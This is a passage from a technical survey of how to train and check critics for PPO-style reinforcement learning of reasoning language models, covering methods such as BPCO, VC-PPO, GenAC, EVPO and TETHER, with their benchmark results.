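Qi and colleagues built BPCO by changing a standard PPO setup one component at a time, using a small test that other developers can copy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound recipe should therefore raise the training reward to nearly 100%, and if the reward stalls or collapses, the fault lies in the optimization. They also measured accuracy on AIME 2025 throughout to catch overfitting.

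Standard PPO collapsed in this test even with $\lambda = 1$, and the first fix was to the policy update rather than the critic. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability. With a limit of 1.2, a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits the change in the probability itself. Training became stable at $\lambda = 1$ but failed again at 0.99, where the critic's errors enter the advantages. They kept 0.99 to stress-test their later changes.

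### Train the critic before the policy moves

Many developers have initialized the critic with the reward model's weights, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that this ruins training on long reasoning tasks. Answers became much shorter and accuracy fell soon after training began. A reward model learns to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predictions start too low and rise as the answer gets longer.

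If the critic's prediction rose by the same amount whichever token came next, the rise would cancel on average, like any baseline. The problem probably comes from the token that ends the answer, because it replaces a low prediction with a real reward. Suppose the critic predicts 0.1 early in an answer and adds 0.001 with each token. Stopping there would earn 0.3 on average, and continuing would earn 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage covers only about the next 20 tokens, so it is about +0.02 for continuing and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 for stopping. Training then favors stopping, although it earns half as much.

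Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO), addresses this problem by pretraining the critic. The policy stays fixed and writes answers while the critic learns to predict their final rewards. The policy starts to learn only after the critic's error levels off. With a pretrained critic, answers no longer collapsed. In *VAPO*, skipping this step caused the drop to 11% on AIME 2024.

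It is less clear how long pretraining should last. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues measured AIME accuracy of 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the critic overfitted after 100 pretraining steps, but the evidence is weak. When they counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded, 150 steps did as well as 100.

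Which answers a critic is pretrained on may matter as much as how many. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.0% of a 35-billion-parameter model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct before reinforcement learning, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 policy updates. A critic that sees only the early answers can learn that long answers are nearly always wrong, and will then underrate the policy just as the policy learns to reason at length. Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained their critic on answers from policies of several strengths. Early in training, it predicted rewards better than a critic pretrained only on the initial policy's answers, and the policy finished with a higher score. The two pretraining sets also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

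Some critics need less preparation. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up in their small test, and in their larger runs they trained the critic alone for only 15 iterations. Venkatraman and colleagues used 20 updates and started the critic from a copy of the policy rather than from the reward model, which tends to give unfinished text lower scores. Developers can also train the policy with group comparison until the critic is ready, as Li2SAO does. If answers shorten sharply in the first steps although the verifier doesn't reward brevity, the critic probably wasn't ready.

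### Teach it the final reward

Many PPO implementations build the critic's training target from its own earlier predictions:

$$\hat{V}_t = V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat{A}_t.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ and an answer of several thousand tokens, the final reward has almost no weight in the early targets. The critic then learns mainly to match its own predictions a few dozen tokens later, and any error in those predictions spreads to earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions cancel and the target is the rollout's reward $R$. A single reward is a noisy estimate of the expected reward, but the noise averages out over many rollouts. Yuan and colleagues argue that a critic, which is trained by regression, tolerates noise better than a policy does.

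The policy's advantages can still use a lower $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues call this separation decoupled GAE, and later recipes have adopted it. When ByteDance removed it from VAPO, accuracy dropped from 60% to 33%. The VC-PPO paper reports a smaller drop, from 41.9% to 29.4%. However, three of the four scores in that comparison are identical to those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic, so it probably measured the effect of a noisier policy update instead.

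Yuan and colleagues also say that the policy can use any critic in this way without adding bias. This is true only at $\lambda = 1$. At lower values, the critic's errors still affect the advantages, whatever target the critic was trained on.

In Qi and colleagues' stress test, training the critic on final rewards made the policy's reward steadier and helped the policy improve faster. A bad target is hard to spot because a critic can look almost perfect when a developer compares it with a target made from its own predictions.

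### Keep predictions inside the reward range

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does the expected reward. The usual critic ends in a linear layer that can put out any number, and in the stress test its predictions drifted outside the range and made training unstable. BPCO passes the layer's output $z$ through a function that can't leave the range:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

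For rewards from 0 to 1, critic outputs of 0, 1 and 10 become predictions of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.97. With this change, the training reward approached its maximum even at $\lambda = 0.99$. Venkatraman and colleagues limit predictions in a similar way by training the critic as a classifier that outputs the probability of success. In early experiments, this worked slightly better than the usual squared error.

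Both methods need a known range, which a verifier provides but a reward model may not. Partial credit also needs a fixed scale. *T1* rewards an agent for the number of tests it passes and sets the scale once for the whole run, so the critic's target means the same thing at every step.

Shen and colleagues keep the linear layer but give it very small starting weights. Compared with a more ordinary starting scale, this cut the critic's early error from 0.72 to 0.45 on their 35-billion-parameter model, though the final errors were close, at 0.21 and 0.24. This new layer has only 2,048 weights, but it accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates. Developers usually shrink the whole gradient when it exceeds a limit, so a huge gradient in one layer also weakens the learning signal for the rest of the network. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 reduced the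 share of updates with a shrunken gradient from 99.7% to 12.5%. The critic's final error was 0.20 either way, so the higher limit seems to matter less than the small starting weights.

### Set lambda by the answer's length

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long answers very differently. At 0.99, the final reward keeps 37% of its weight 100 tokens back, but 10,000 tokens back it keeps less than one part in $10^{43}$. VAPO introduced a rule that adapts to the length. The weights that GAE gives to successive changes in prediction add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. ByteDance made this distance a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the answer's length $L$:

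$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha},$$

which hardly depends on the length. It depends heavily on $\alpha$, and the recipes disagree about that by a factor of 30.

| Recipe | Setting | $\lambda$ for 10,000 tokens | Weight of the final reward for the first token |
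|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | Fixed | 0.95 | Practically 0 |
| VAPO | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| BPCO | $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
| SAO and S3AC | $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

Even with VAPO's rule, the first token gets practically no direct share of the reward. The rule also gives a negative $\lambda$ for very short answers (fewer than 20 tokens when $\alpha = 0.05$), so developers whose answers vary in length need to set a minimum $\lambda$.

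Good evidence suggests that setting $\lambda$ slightly below 1 can help. Venkatraman and colleagues compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.999888, which leaves the final reward with 40% of its weight 8,192 tokens earlier. The lower value gave clearly higher rewards on Reasoning Gym, both with an ordinary critic and with a privileged one. They note that developers who try only 0.95 and 1, as DeepSeek did for R1, would miss this narrow range.

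Much lower values of $\lambda$ sometimes work too. With its pretrained critic, VC-PPO scored 41.3% on AIME at $\lambda = 0.95$, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. In the runs with $\lambda$ below 1, the training signal for early tokens came almost entirely from the critic's predictions, and the critic had been trained on final rewards. This works only if the critic is right about what happens over the next few dozen tokens. In BPCO's small test, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 declined after an early peak. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. Qi and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.4$ as the best compromise.

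A developer with a new critic has reason to start near $\alpha = 1.5$, where the real reward still counts for about half, and to lower $\alpha$ only if progress is slow and the critic has proved accurate. If training reward rises while scores on other problems fall, $\lambda$ may be too low, though overfitting produces the same pattern.

### Leave the advantages alone and update the critic faster

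BPCO also does not rescale advantages across each batch. Rescaling magnifies estimation errors late in training, and the sign of this problem is that advantages keep growing after the training reward is nearly perfect. Omitting it brought only modest gains on a larger set, where the policy still had much to learn, but Qi and colleagues recommend omitting it there too.

The critic has to follow a policy that keeps changing, so every recipe gives it a higher learning rate than the policy. The critic's rate is twice the policy's in VC-PPO and VAPO, five times in SAO and S3AC, ten times in BPCO's small test, and thirty times in T1. SAO and S3AC also train the critic twice on each batch of rollouts.

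Hou and colleagues tested this second update in SAO, along with freezing the critic's attention layers. The critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and they traced most of the instability to the attention layers, so they trained only the expert layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes GRPO with SAO's clipping rule for comparison.

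| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two critic updates, attention frozen (SAO) | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update, attention frozen | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Two critic updates, all layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO, no critic | 93.5 | 70.8 |

Each change mattered a lot on one test and less on the other. SAO fell slightly below GRPO on BeyondAIME without the second update, and below GRPO on AIME 2025 without frozen attention. Its lead over GRPO therefore depended on details of critic training that someone could easily miss on a first attempt. The second update clearly improved the critic's explained variance only after about 400 steps.

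Freezing attention may not suit every model. Hou and colleagues tested it on one mixture-of-experts model, and BPCO works without it. Shen and colleagues do freeze attention during pretraining, but they found the largest early gradients in the new output layer. If a critic's gradients are far larger than the policy's, or its explained variance falls while the policy improves, the critic probably needs one of these remedies.

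However fast the critic learns, it must predict an answer's value before it trains on that answer's reward. SPO follows the same order when it updates its counts only after computing the advantage. Venkatraman and colleagues enforce this order by storing rollouts for critic training only after computing their advantages. The critic tolerates old data better than the policy does, so they let it use each stored rollout twice.

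### How BPCO compares with groups of 16

After the small test, Qi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. They compared three methods, all with DPPO's limit on policy changes. The group method was Dr. GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. The older critic recipe already trained the critic on final rewards and set $\lambda$ by answer length. BPCO added only bounded predictions and unscaled advantages to that recipe. Both critic methods used one answer per prompt, and all three methods generated the same number of answers per iteration.

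BPCO beat both alternatives on training reward and on AIME 2025, and its critic had higher explained variance than the older recipe's. Removing the bound from a BPCO run slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, so the bound still helped on the larger set.

Qi and colleagues then trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems. On the version that had already learned to reason, the older critic recipe plateaued on AIME after 100 steps, while BPCO kept improving and finished ahead of Dr. GRPO. On the base version, BPCO and Dr. GRPO did about equally well. A critic can therefore replace a group of 16 sampled answers on these tasks, but not reliably unless it is trained well.

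As in the rubric experiment, BPCO's lead over Dr. GRPO may come partly from covering 16 times as many prompts per iteration, and the comparison leaves out the compute the critic uses.

Shen and colleagues compared a critic with GRPO-X, a modernized GRPO, and removed the difference in prompts by sampling groups for both methods. On a 397-billion-parameter model with eight answers per prompt, the critic raised the average over five benchmarks from 85.1% to 87.3% and improved the score on each one. On the 35-billion-parameter model, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 76.4% to 80.5%. About 1.5 points of that gain came from also using the critic to predict each prompt's difficulty in advance and favor prompts that the policy solves about half the time. The gains on two 1.5-billion-parameter models were 0.6 and 1.9 points.

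These results are the better evidence that a critic helps on checkable problems even when a group average is available, since the group already supplied a baseline for each prompt. Shen and colleagues did not repeat their training runs with different random seeds, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

### What a privileged critic may read

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information the policy never has. A critic for math problems can read the correct answer, and a critic for a rubric task can read the rubric. Seeing the solution to a Sudoku puzzle, for example, helps a real critic a lot because it can judge a half-filled grid without first solving the puzzle, though a perfect critic might gain nothing because the puzzle already determines its solution.

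Like any baseline, the critic's extra information must be independent of the next token the policy draws, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, and so do the other answers in a group and their rewards, because the policy samples those answers separately. The current answer's later tokens, its final reward and any later feedback on it can all depend on the next token, so they do not qualify.

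A critic that could read an answer's final reward would predict it exactly. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage $R - V$ would then be zero for every token of every answer, and the policy would learn nothing. Leaking only some of this information to the critic would still remove part of the learning signal. In a task with several turns, the critic may therefore use an error message from the third turn for predictions made after it arrives, but not for predictions for the first two turns.

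Venkatraman and colleagues tested the idea with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three kinds of task. In CodeIO, the policy works out a program's output from its input, or finds an input that produces a given output. In Sudoku, it fills in one cell per turn. All runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic could help only by reducing noise. The table ranks the methods by final training reward, averaged over two or three runs.

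| Task | Answers per prompt | What the privileged critic also read | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | The correct answer | Privileged critic | Ordinary critic | – |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | The correct answer | Privileged critic | Ordinary critic | Group mean |
| CodeIO | 4 | The other three answers and their rewards | Privileged critic | Group mean | Ordinary critic |
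| Sudoku | 4 | The solved grid | Privileged critic | Group mean | Ordinary critic |

The ordinary critic lost to the group mean only slightly on CodeIO but clearly on Sudoku. Sudoku is the only one of these tasks with many turns, so the usual argument would have favored a critic there. But long tasks can also make the critic's own job harder. To judge an early move, an ordinary critic has to work out whether the partial grid still leads to a solution, and with only 20 updates of preparation it did this badly. The privileged critic just had to compare the grid with the solution, and Sudoku was where the extra information helped most. (Venkatraman and colleagues also tried mixing the ordinary critic's predictions with the group mean, which recovered much of the loss.)

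CodeIO is useful for developers who have no reference answers, because the critic reads only the answers already sampled in the group. However, this version needs several answers per prompt, so it loses the main practical advantage of a critic.

Privileged information can also speed up overfitting. In BPCO's small test, a critic that read the reference answers made the policy learn faster, but AIME accuracy peaked earlier and then declined. On the 40,300 problems, the same information improved both learning speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

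### What a critic costs

Hou and colleagues point out that a full-size critic roughly doubles the memory that training needs for model weights. The critic also has to process every answer twice, once to make predictions and again to learn. Venkatraman and colleagues added two machines with eight GPUs each for the critic's work, going from two machines to four on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight, from three to five on CodeIO, and from four to six on Sudoku. Their comparison matched the number of answers but not the computation, so it is unknown how well the group mean would have done with the same hardware.

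Developers can also alternate between running the policy and the critic on the same GPUs. T1 does this with a 122-billion-parameter policy. This requires fewer machines but takes longer, because the two models don't run at the same time.

Shen and colleagues report that each policy update took 27% to 40% longer with a critic than with GRPO-X. Training with the critic would therefore have to reach the same score in 21% to 29% fewer updates to take the same total time. On long agent tasks, making only one attempt per task can save more time than the critic adds, as it did in Bai and colleagues' runs with Python. Short problems involve less waiting, so there the critic has to justify the added time through faster learning or a better final score.

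Using a smaller critic is one way to reduce the compute needed for training. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO; Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter critic was enough for the larger policy.

AsyPPO uses two small critics, divides the answers to each prompt equally between them, and averages their predictions. Without this division, adding the second critic didn't help, because both critics started from the same pre-trained model and saw the same data, so they made nearly the same errors. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics trained this way could guide the 14-billion-parameter policy. Peak memory was about 20% lower than with a full-size critic, and each training step took about 20 seconds less. Adding more than two critics helped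 little.

With two 4-billion-parameter critics, AsyPPO beat GRPO by about 3 points on average over four mathematics tests. The gain may not come entirely from the critics' predictions, because AsyPPO also uses disagreement between the critics to decide which tokens to train on. It ignores the advantages of the 20% of tokens on which the critics agree most, which raised accuracy by about 6 points in a separate test with heavy reuse of data. AsyPPO also needs several answers per prompt to divide between the critics, and Liu and colleagues found that groups of 32 worked well. It therefore suits developers who already sample groups and want a critic that takes less compute, but not those who train on single answers.

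Tuning is the part of critic training that is least visible in published comparisons, because they usually report only the settings that worked. A developer has to choose the critic's starting weights, pretraining data, learning rate, number of updates and $\lambda$, and a poor choice can reduce performance by more than the critic improves it. In VC-PPO, going from 50 to 100 pretraining steps changed AIME accuracy by almost 10 points. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that developers could spread the work over many runs by pretraining one critic and reusing it, but they haven't tested this.

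## How to check whether a critic is accurate enough

A policy can improve even with a bad critic, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the critic, so developers need to check the critic directly. The quickest check is to compare the critic's predictions for a set of answers with the rewards those answers later received. Better tests require generating extra answers, so developers run them less often because of the added compute.

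### Explained variance

For final rewards $R$ and predictions $V$ in a batch, explained variance is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the critic predicted 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The errors have a variance of 0.10 and the rewards a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is 0.6. Predicting 0.5 for every answer would give 0, and the same four predictions in reverse order would give −1. When $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - V$, so explained variance directly measures the fraction of the variance in the advantages that the critic removes, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out.

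A good explained variance depends on the task. If the policy solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a perfect critic that is given only the prompt has an explained variance of 0.64, because the remaining variance is due to chance. The average of seven other answers to the same prompt reaches 0.59. A critic at 0.5 would therefore be a far better baseline than a constant, but a worse one than this leave-one-out average from a group of eight. Developers who already sample groups can calculate explained variance for both the critic and the leave-one-out average and compare them.

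A constant error in the critic's predictions does not change explained variance. Adding 0.3 to all four predictions in the example leaves explained variance at 0.6, although every advantage falls by 0.3, so it also helps to compare the average prediction with the average reward.

### How a bad critic can get a high score

Qi and colleagues found a more serious problem, which arises when the targets used to measure explained variance contain the critic's own predictions. In their small test with $\lambda = 0.99$, explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable.

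As an extreme example, suppose a critic's prediction rises steadily from 0 to 1 over every 1,000-token answer, whether or not the answer is correct, and half of the answers are correct. With $\lambda = 0$, the target for each token is the prediction at the next token, so the critic is off by only 0.001 at every token except the last. Its explained variance is 0.99 against these targets but −0.33 against the real rewards, which is worse than predicting a constant.

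Developers should measure a critic's explained variance against observed rewards, using answers the critic hasn't trained on yet. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, did this every 50 steps on a separate set of attempts. Its two critics reached explained variances of 0.76 and 0.79.

An accurate critic doesn't guarantee that the policy is performing well. In some PPO runs in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic's explained variance was above 0.95 late in training, after the reward had collapsed. The returns of a policy that keeps failing may be easy to predict.

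### Telling answers apart, not just problems

A critic can also score well just by recognizing which problems are hard, as PPO's critic did in the VinePPO experiments. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested for this with a critic trained with PPO on mathematics for 800 steps. They showed it the beginnings of 1,024 answers, eight for each of 128 problems. They then calculated how often it gave a correct answer a higher value than a wrong one, first across all problems and then only between answers to the same problem. Guessing would score 0.5 on either measure.

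| Tokens the critic had read | Across all problems | Within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, the critic's predictions reflected the difficulty of the problem almost fully but contained almost no information about the attempt itself, so at that point the critic could add little to a group average.

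Explained variance is still useful for following a single run. Across nine versions of the critic saved during training, explained variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the critic's ability to rank answers to the same problem. But a critic can rank answers well and still make predictions that are too high or too low. Between steps 200 and 300, the ranking improved slightly, while the share of predictions outside the possible range of 0 to 1 rose from 4% to 56%.

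Li, Li and colleagues also found a bias towards short answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower predictions (correlation −0.43). This bias would cancel on average if the critic were used only as a baseline. When they used its raw predictions as the reward, however, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps and its test accuracy fell by 17 points. The bias can also affect the policy when $\lambda$ is below 1, so developers should check for it before lowering $\lambda$.

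The test conditions need to match the training run, so a critic that passed its tests under one token limit may need testing again under another. When the same researchers cut long answers off at 1,024 tokens and compared the critic's predictions with how the full answers ended, explained variance was 0.55. When the policy itself had to stop at 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of answers finished, and explained variance fell to −0.49.

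### Comparing predictions with repeated continuations

An observed reward is a single draw, so it can't show whether a prediction of 0.7 at one point in one answer was right. To find out, a developer can average the rewards of $K$ continuations from that point, as VinePPO does:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}.$$

If the true chance of success is 0.5, this estimate is typically off by 0.125 with 16 continuations and by 0.03 with 256. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 128 to 256 continuations at each of 19 points in each of 64 answers, stopping early once the 95% confidence interval was within ±0.04. That comes to at least 155,000 continuations, about the number of answers in 300 of the paper's training steps.

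Comparing two critics takes far fewer continuations per point than measuring one critic's error. Noise in the estimates adds the same amount to both critics' average squared errors, so it doesn't favor either one. Shan and colleagues used only 16 continuations per point, but covered 14,190 points. AC2's training already continues each partial answer 16 times, so a similar check there takes almost no extra computation.

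Li, Yan and colleagues found that the estimated chance of success often changed sharply from one point in an answer to the next, while the critic's predictions barely changed. They call this value flattening. As PPO training went on, the critic became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

Average error can hide this problem. Suppose the true values at three points in an answer are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2. A critic that predicts 0.5 at all three has an average squared error of 0.06. Another that predicts 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 has a similar error, 0.04, but only this critic shows that the first step helped and the next did harm. A useful check therefore separates the error in an answer's average value from the error in the changes around that average. The first critic's error is entirely in the changes, which are what matter for credit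 assignment.

Part of the cause may be the way critics learn. When every position in an answer has the same final reward $R$ as its target, the average loss over $T$ positions is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar{V} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar{V})^2,$$

where $\bar{V}$ is the critic's average prediction for the answer. The last term penalizes any variation within the answer. With unlimited data this does no harm, because the true expected reward still gives the lowest loss over many answers. In a limited run, though, a flat prediction is an easy way to reduce the loss. Neighboring positions also share nearly all their text, so training on every one of them mostly repeats the same update.

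Li, Yan and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus an extra position near the end of long answers. This reduced the critic's error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5%, compared with 48.5% for PPO and 47.9% for GRPO.

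The explanation is less certain than the result, because three randomly placed positions should also weaken the penalty on variation, yet they gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. The choice of positions clearly matters, and developers may have to tune it for other tasks.

### Choosing the better of several next steps

Ranking tests check whether a critic scores good next steps above bad ones. Shan and colleagues sampled several possible next passages from the same point, estimated the value of each from 32 continuations, and counted how often the critic scored the best passage highest. They compared an ordinary critic with one they designed, which reasons in text before giving a score.

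| Passages to choose from | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Even a perfect critic would score below 100% here, because 32 continuations aren't enough to reliably rank passages of nearly equal value. Still, the ordinary critic scored only a little above chance, and in the VinePPO experiments PPO's critic was close to chance for most of training.

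This test matters most for methods that rely on the difference between two predictions, as GAE does at low $\lambda$. *Knowing When to Ask* uses such a difference as the advantage for each segment of an attempt, and argues that a high explained variance makes the sign of that advantage reliable. That doesn't follow if most of the explained variance comes from recognizing difficult tasks, because a task's difficulty shifts both predictions equally and cancels in the subtraction. If each prediction has an independent error of 0.1, the difference is typically off by 0.14, and many individual steps have a smaller effect than that.

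### A critic that reasons before it scores

Shan and colleagues built their reasoning critic, GenAC, after finding that larger ordinary critics were hardly better than smaller ones. They fixed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They tuned the learning rate and training length for each size and trained every critic with ten random seeds. Error was similar at all sizes but varied sharply between seeds, so a developer who tests only one seed could mistake a lucky run for a better design.

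They offer an explanation from complexity theory. An ordinary critic predicts in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computation steps it can do in sequence. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values take a long chain of dependent steps to calculate. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no model of fixed depth can calculate those values exactly for inputs of every size. A model that writes out its reasoning can get around this limit because each new token can build on the previous ones.

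The argument shows that hard cases exist, but not that ordinary mathematics answers are among them. The theorem concerns exact values under the best possible policy, whereas a critic needs only approximate values for the current one. The reasoning may also have to grow with the size of the problem, and GenAC's critic can write at most 1,024 tokens. Ordinary critics also seem not to have reached their limit, since training them at just three positions improved them without any added reasoning. Critic size can matter too. In the AsyPPO experiments, a 14-billion-parameter policy needed a larger critic than an 8-billion-parameter one did.

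GenAC divides an answer into passages of about 120 tokens. After each passage, the critic reads the problem and the answer so far, writes a short analysis, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the system divides by 10. The critic first learns the format by imitating analyses from GPT-5. It then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$1 - (R - \hat{v})^2,$$

where $\hat{v}$ is its prediction and $R$ is the reward that the policy's answer received. A prediction of 0.6 earns 0.84 if the answer turns out correct and 0.64 if it is wrong. On average, the critic earns most by predicting the true chance of success.

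GPT-5 itself predicted poorly, even with the policy's size and average reward in the prompt. The table gives average squared errors.

| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3 8B after imitating GPT-5 | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 could not reliably predict how often this model would go wrong after a correct partial solution, and the two facts in the prompt helped only a little. Training on the model's actual results helped much more. This training worked nearly as well without the GPT-5 examples, with a final error of 0.056.

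The reasoning critic had lower error than the ordinary one at every size, improved as it got larger and varied less between seeds. It reduced error by 20% on problems like those in its training data and by about 50% on each of two unfamiliar sets, AIME 2024 and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

The policy benefited less. Shan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with each method for 200 steps, using eight answers per prompt, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests.

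| Method | Runs | Average accuracy (%) | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3 | 50.0 | 49.5–50.2 |
| RLOO | 1 | 49.9 | – |
| VC-PPO (ordinary pretrained critic) | 3 | 50.9 | 50.4–51.2 |
| GenAC | 1 | 51.9 | – |

GenAC finished 1.9 points above GRPO's average but only 0.7 above the best VC-PPO run. It beat VC-PPO's average on three of the six tests, and nearly all of its lead came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two small sets of competition problems. Because there was only one GenAC run, its lead over VC-PPO could be partly luck, although the gap was still growing when training ended.

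Shan and colleagues estimate that a GenAC training step takes 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step and 3.8 times as much as a GRPO step. They didn't test whether GRPO would catch up if given the same computation. Most of the extra computation comes from the critic's written analyses, so scoring an answer at 5 places instead of 33 would reduce the total to about 2.1 times GRPO's. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and they haven't tested how much accuracy would be lost.

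### Relying on the critic only as far as it deserves

Developers can limit the damage from a bad critic without improving it. For each prompt, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the critic's explained variance over the group's answers. It uses the critic if the result is above zero and the group average otherwise. Zero is a sensible threshold because explained variance is positive only when the critic beats a constant prediction, and for answers to a single prompt that constant is the group average.

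EVPO scored higher than PPO and GRPO on all four tasks. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics it scored 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. Each score is the method's best during training, measured on only 32 test problems per task, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Pan and colleagues also tried thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best.

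EVPO's all-or-nothing switch relies on explained variance, which is noisy when estimated from a handful of answers. Explained variance also ignores constant error, so EVPO can use a critic whose predictions are all too high by the same amount. Finally, EVPO selects the baseline using the same rewards it then subtracts the baseline from, so the baseline depends on the answers being scored and can bias the update.

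TETHER, from Venkatraman and colleagues, mixes the two baselines instead:

$$b_t = (1 - \rho)\, b^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V(s_t).$$

Here $b^{\text{LOO}}$ is the leave-one-out average, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. After each batch, TETHER finds the weight that would have best predicted that batch's rewards and moves $\rho$ 5% of the way towards it. The new weight takes effect in the next batch, so no answer's reward affects its own baseline. $\rho$ is 0 at the start of training, when the critic is least accurate.

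If both baselines are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weight is

$$\rho^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{group}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{group}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{critic}}^2},$$

where the two $\sigma$ terms are their typical errors. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.5 and groups of eight, the group's typical error is 0.19. The last column shows the baseline when the other answers average 0.4 and the critic predicts 0.8.

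| Critic's typical error | Best weight $\rho$ | Typical error of the mixture | Resulting baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

A critic with twice the group's error gets only a fifth of the weight, and the mixture is still slightly better than the group alone. When the two are equally accurate, mixing them reduces the error by almost a third, which EVPO's switch can't do.

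TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried. It also beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs for which the policy gets three attempts with feedback from a proof checker. It matched the group mean on CodeIO and did worse than it on Sudoku.

Sudoku is a surprising failure because its fitted weight on the critic was the highest of the four. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the ordinary critic did poorly on Sudoku because its bad predictions early in training held the policy back for the rest of the run. This would explain why a mixture that starts from the group mean did better than the critic alone, but not why it did worse than the group mean. TETHER may have done worse because it uses a single weight for the whole answer. Values are easier to predict once a grid is nearly full, so accurate late predictions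 may make the critic's weight too high for the early moves. Venkatraman and colleagues propose separate weights for different parts of an answer but haven't tested them.

TETHER needs both a group of answers and a critic, so it saves no compute and can't help with single answers. It suits developers who already run GRPO and want to try a critic at low risk. The fitted weight $\rho$ is also a useful measurement, because a value that stays near zero means the critic adds almost nothing to the group average.

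### Symptoms and responses

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
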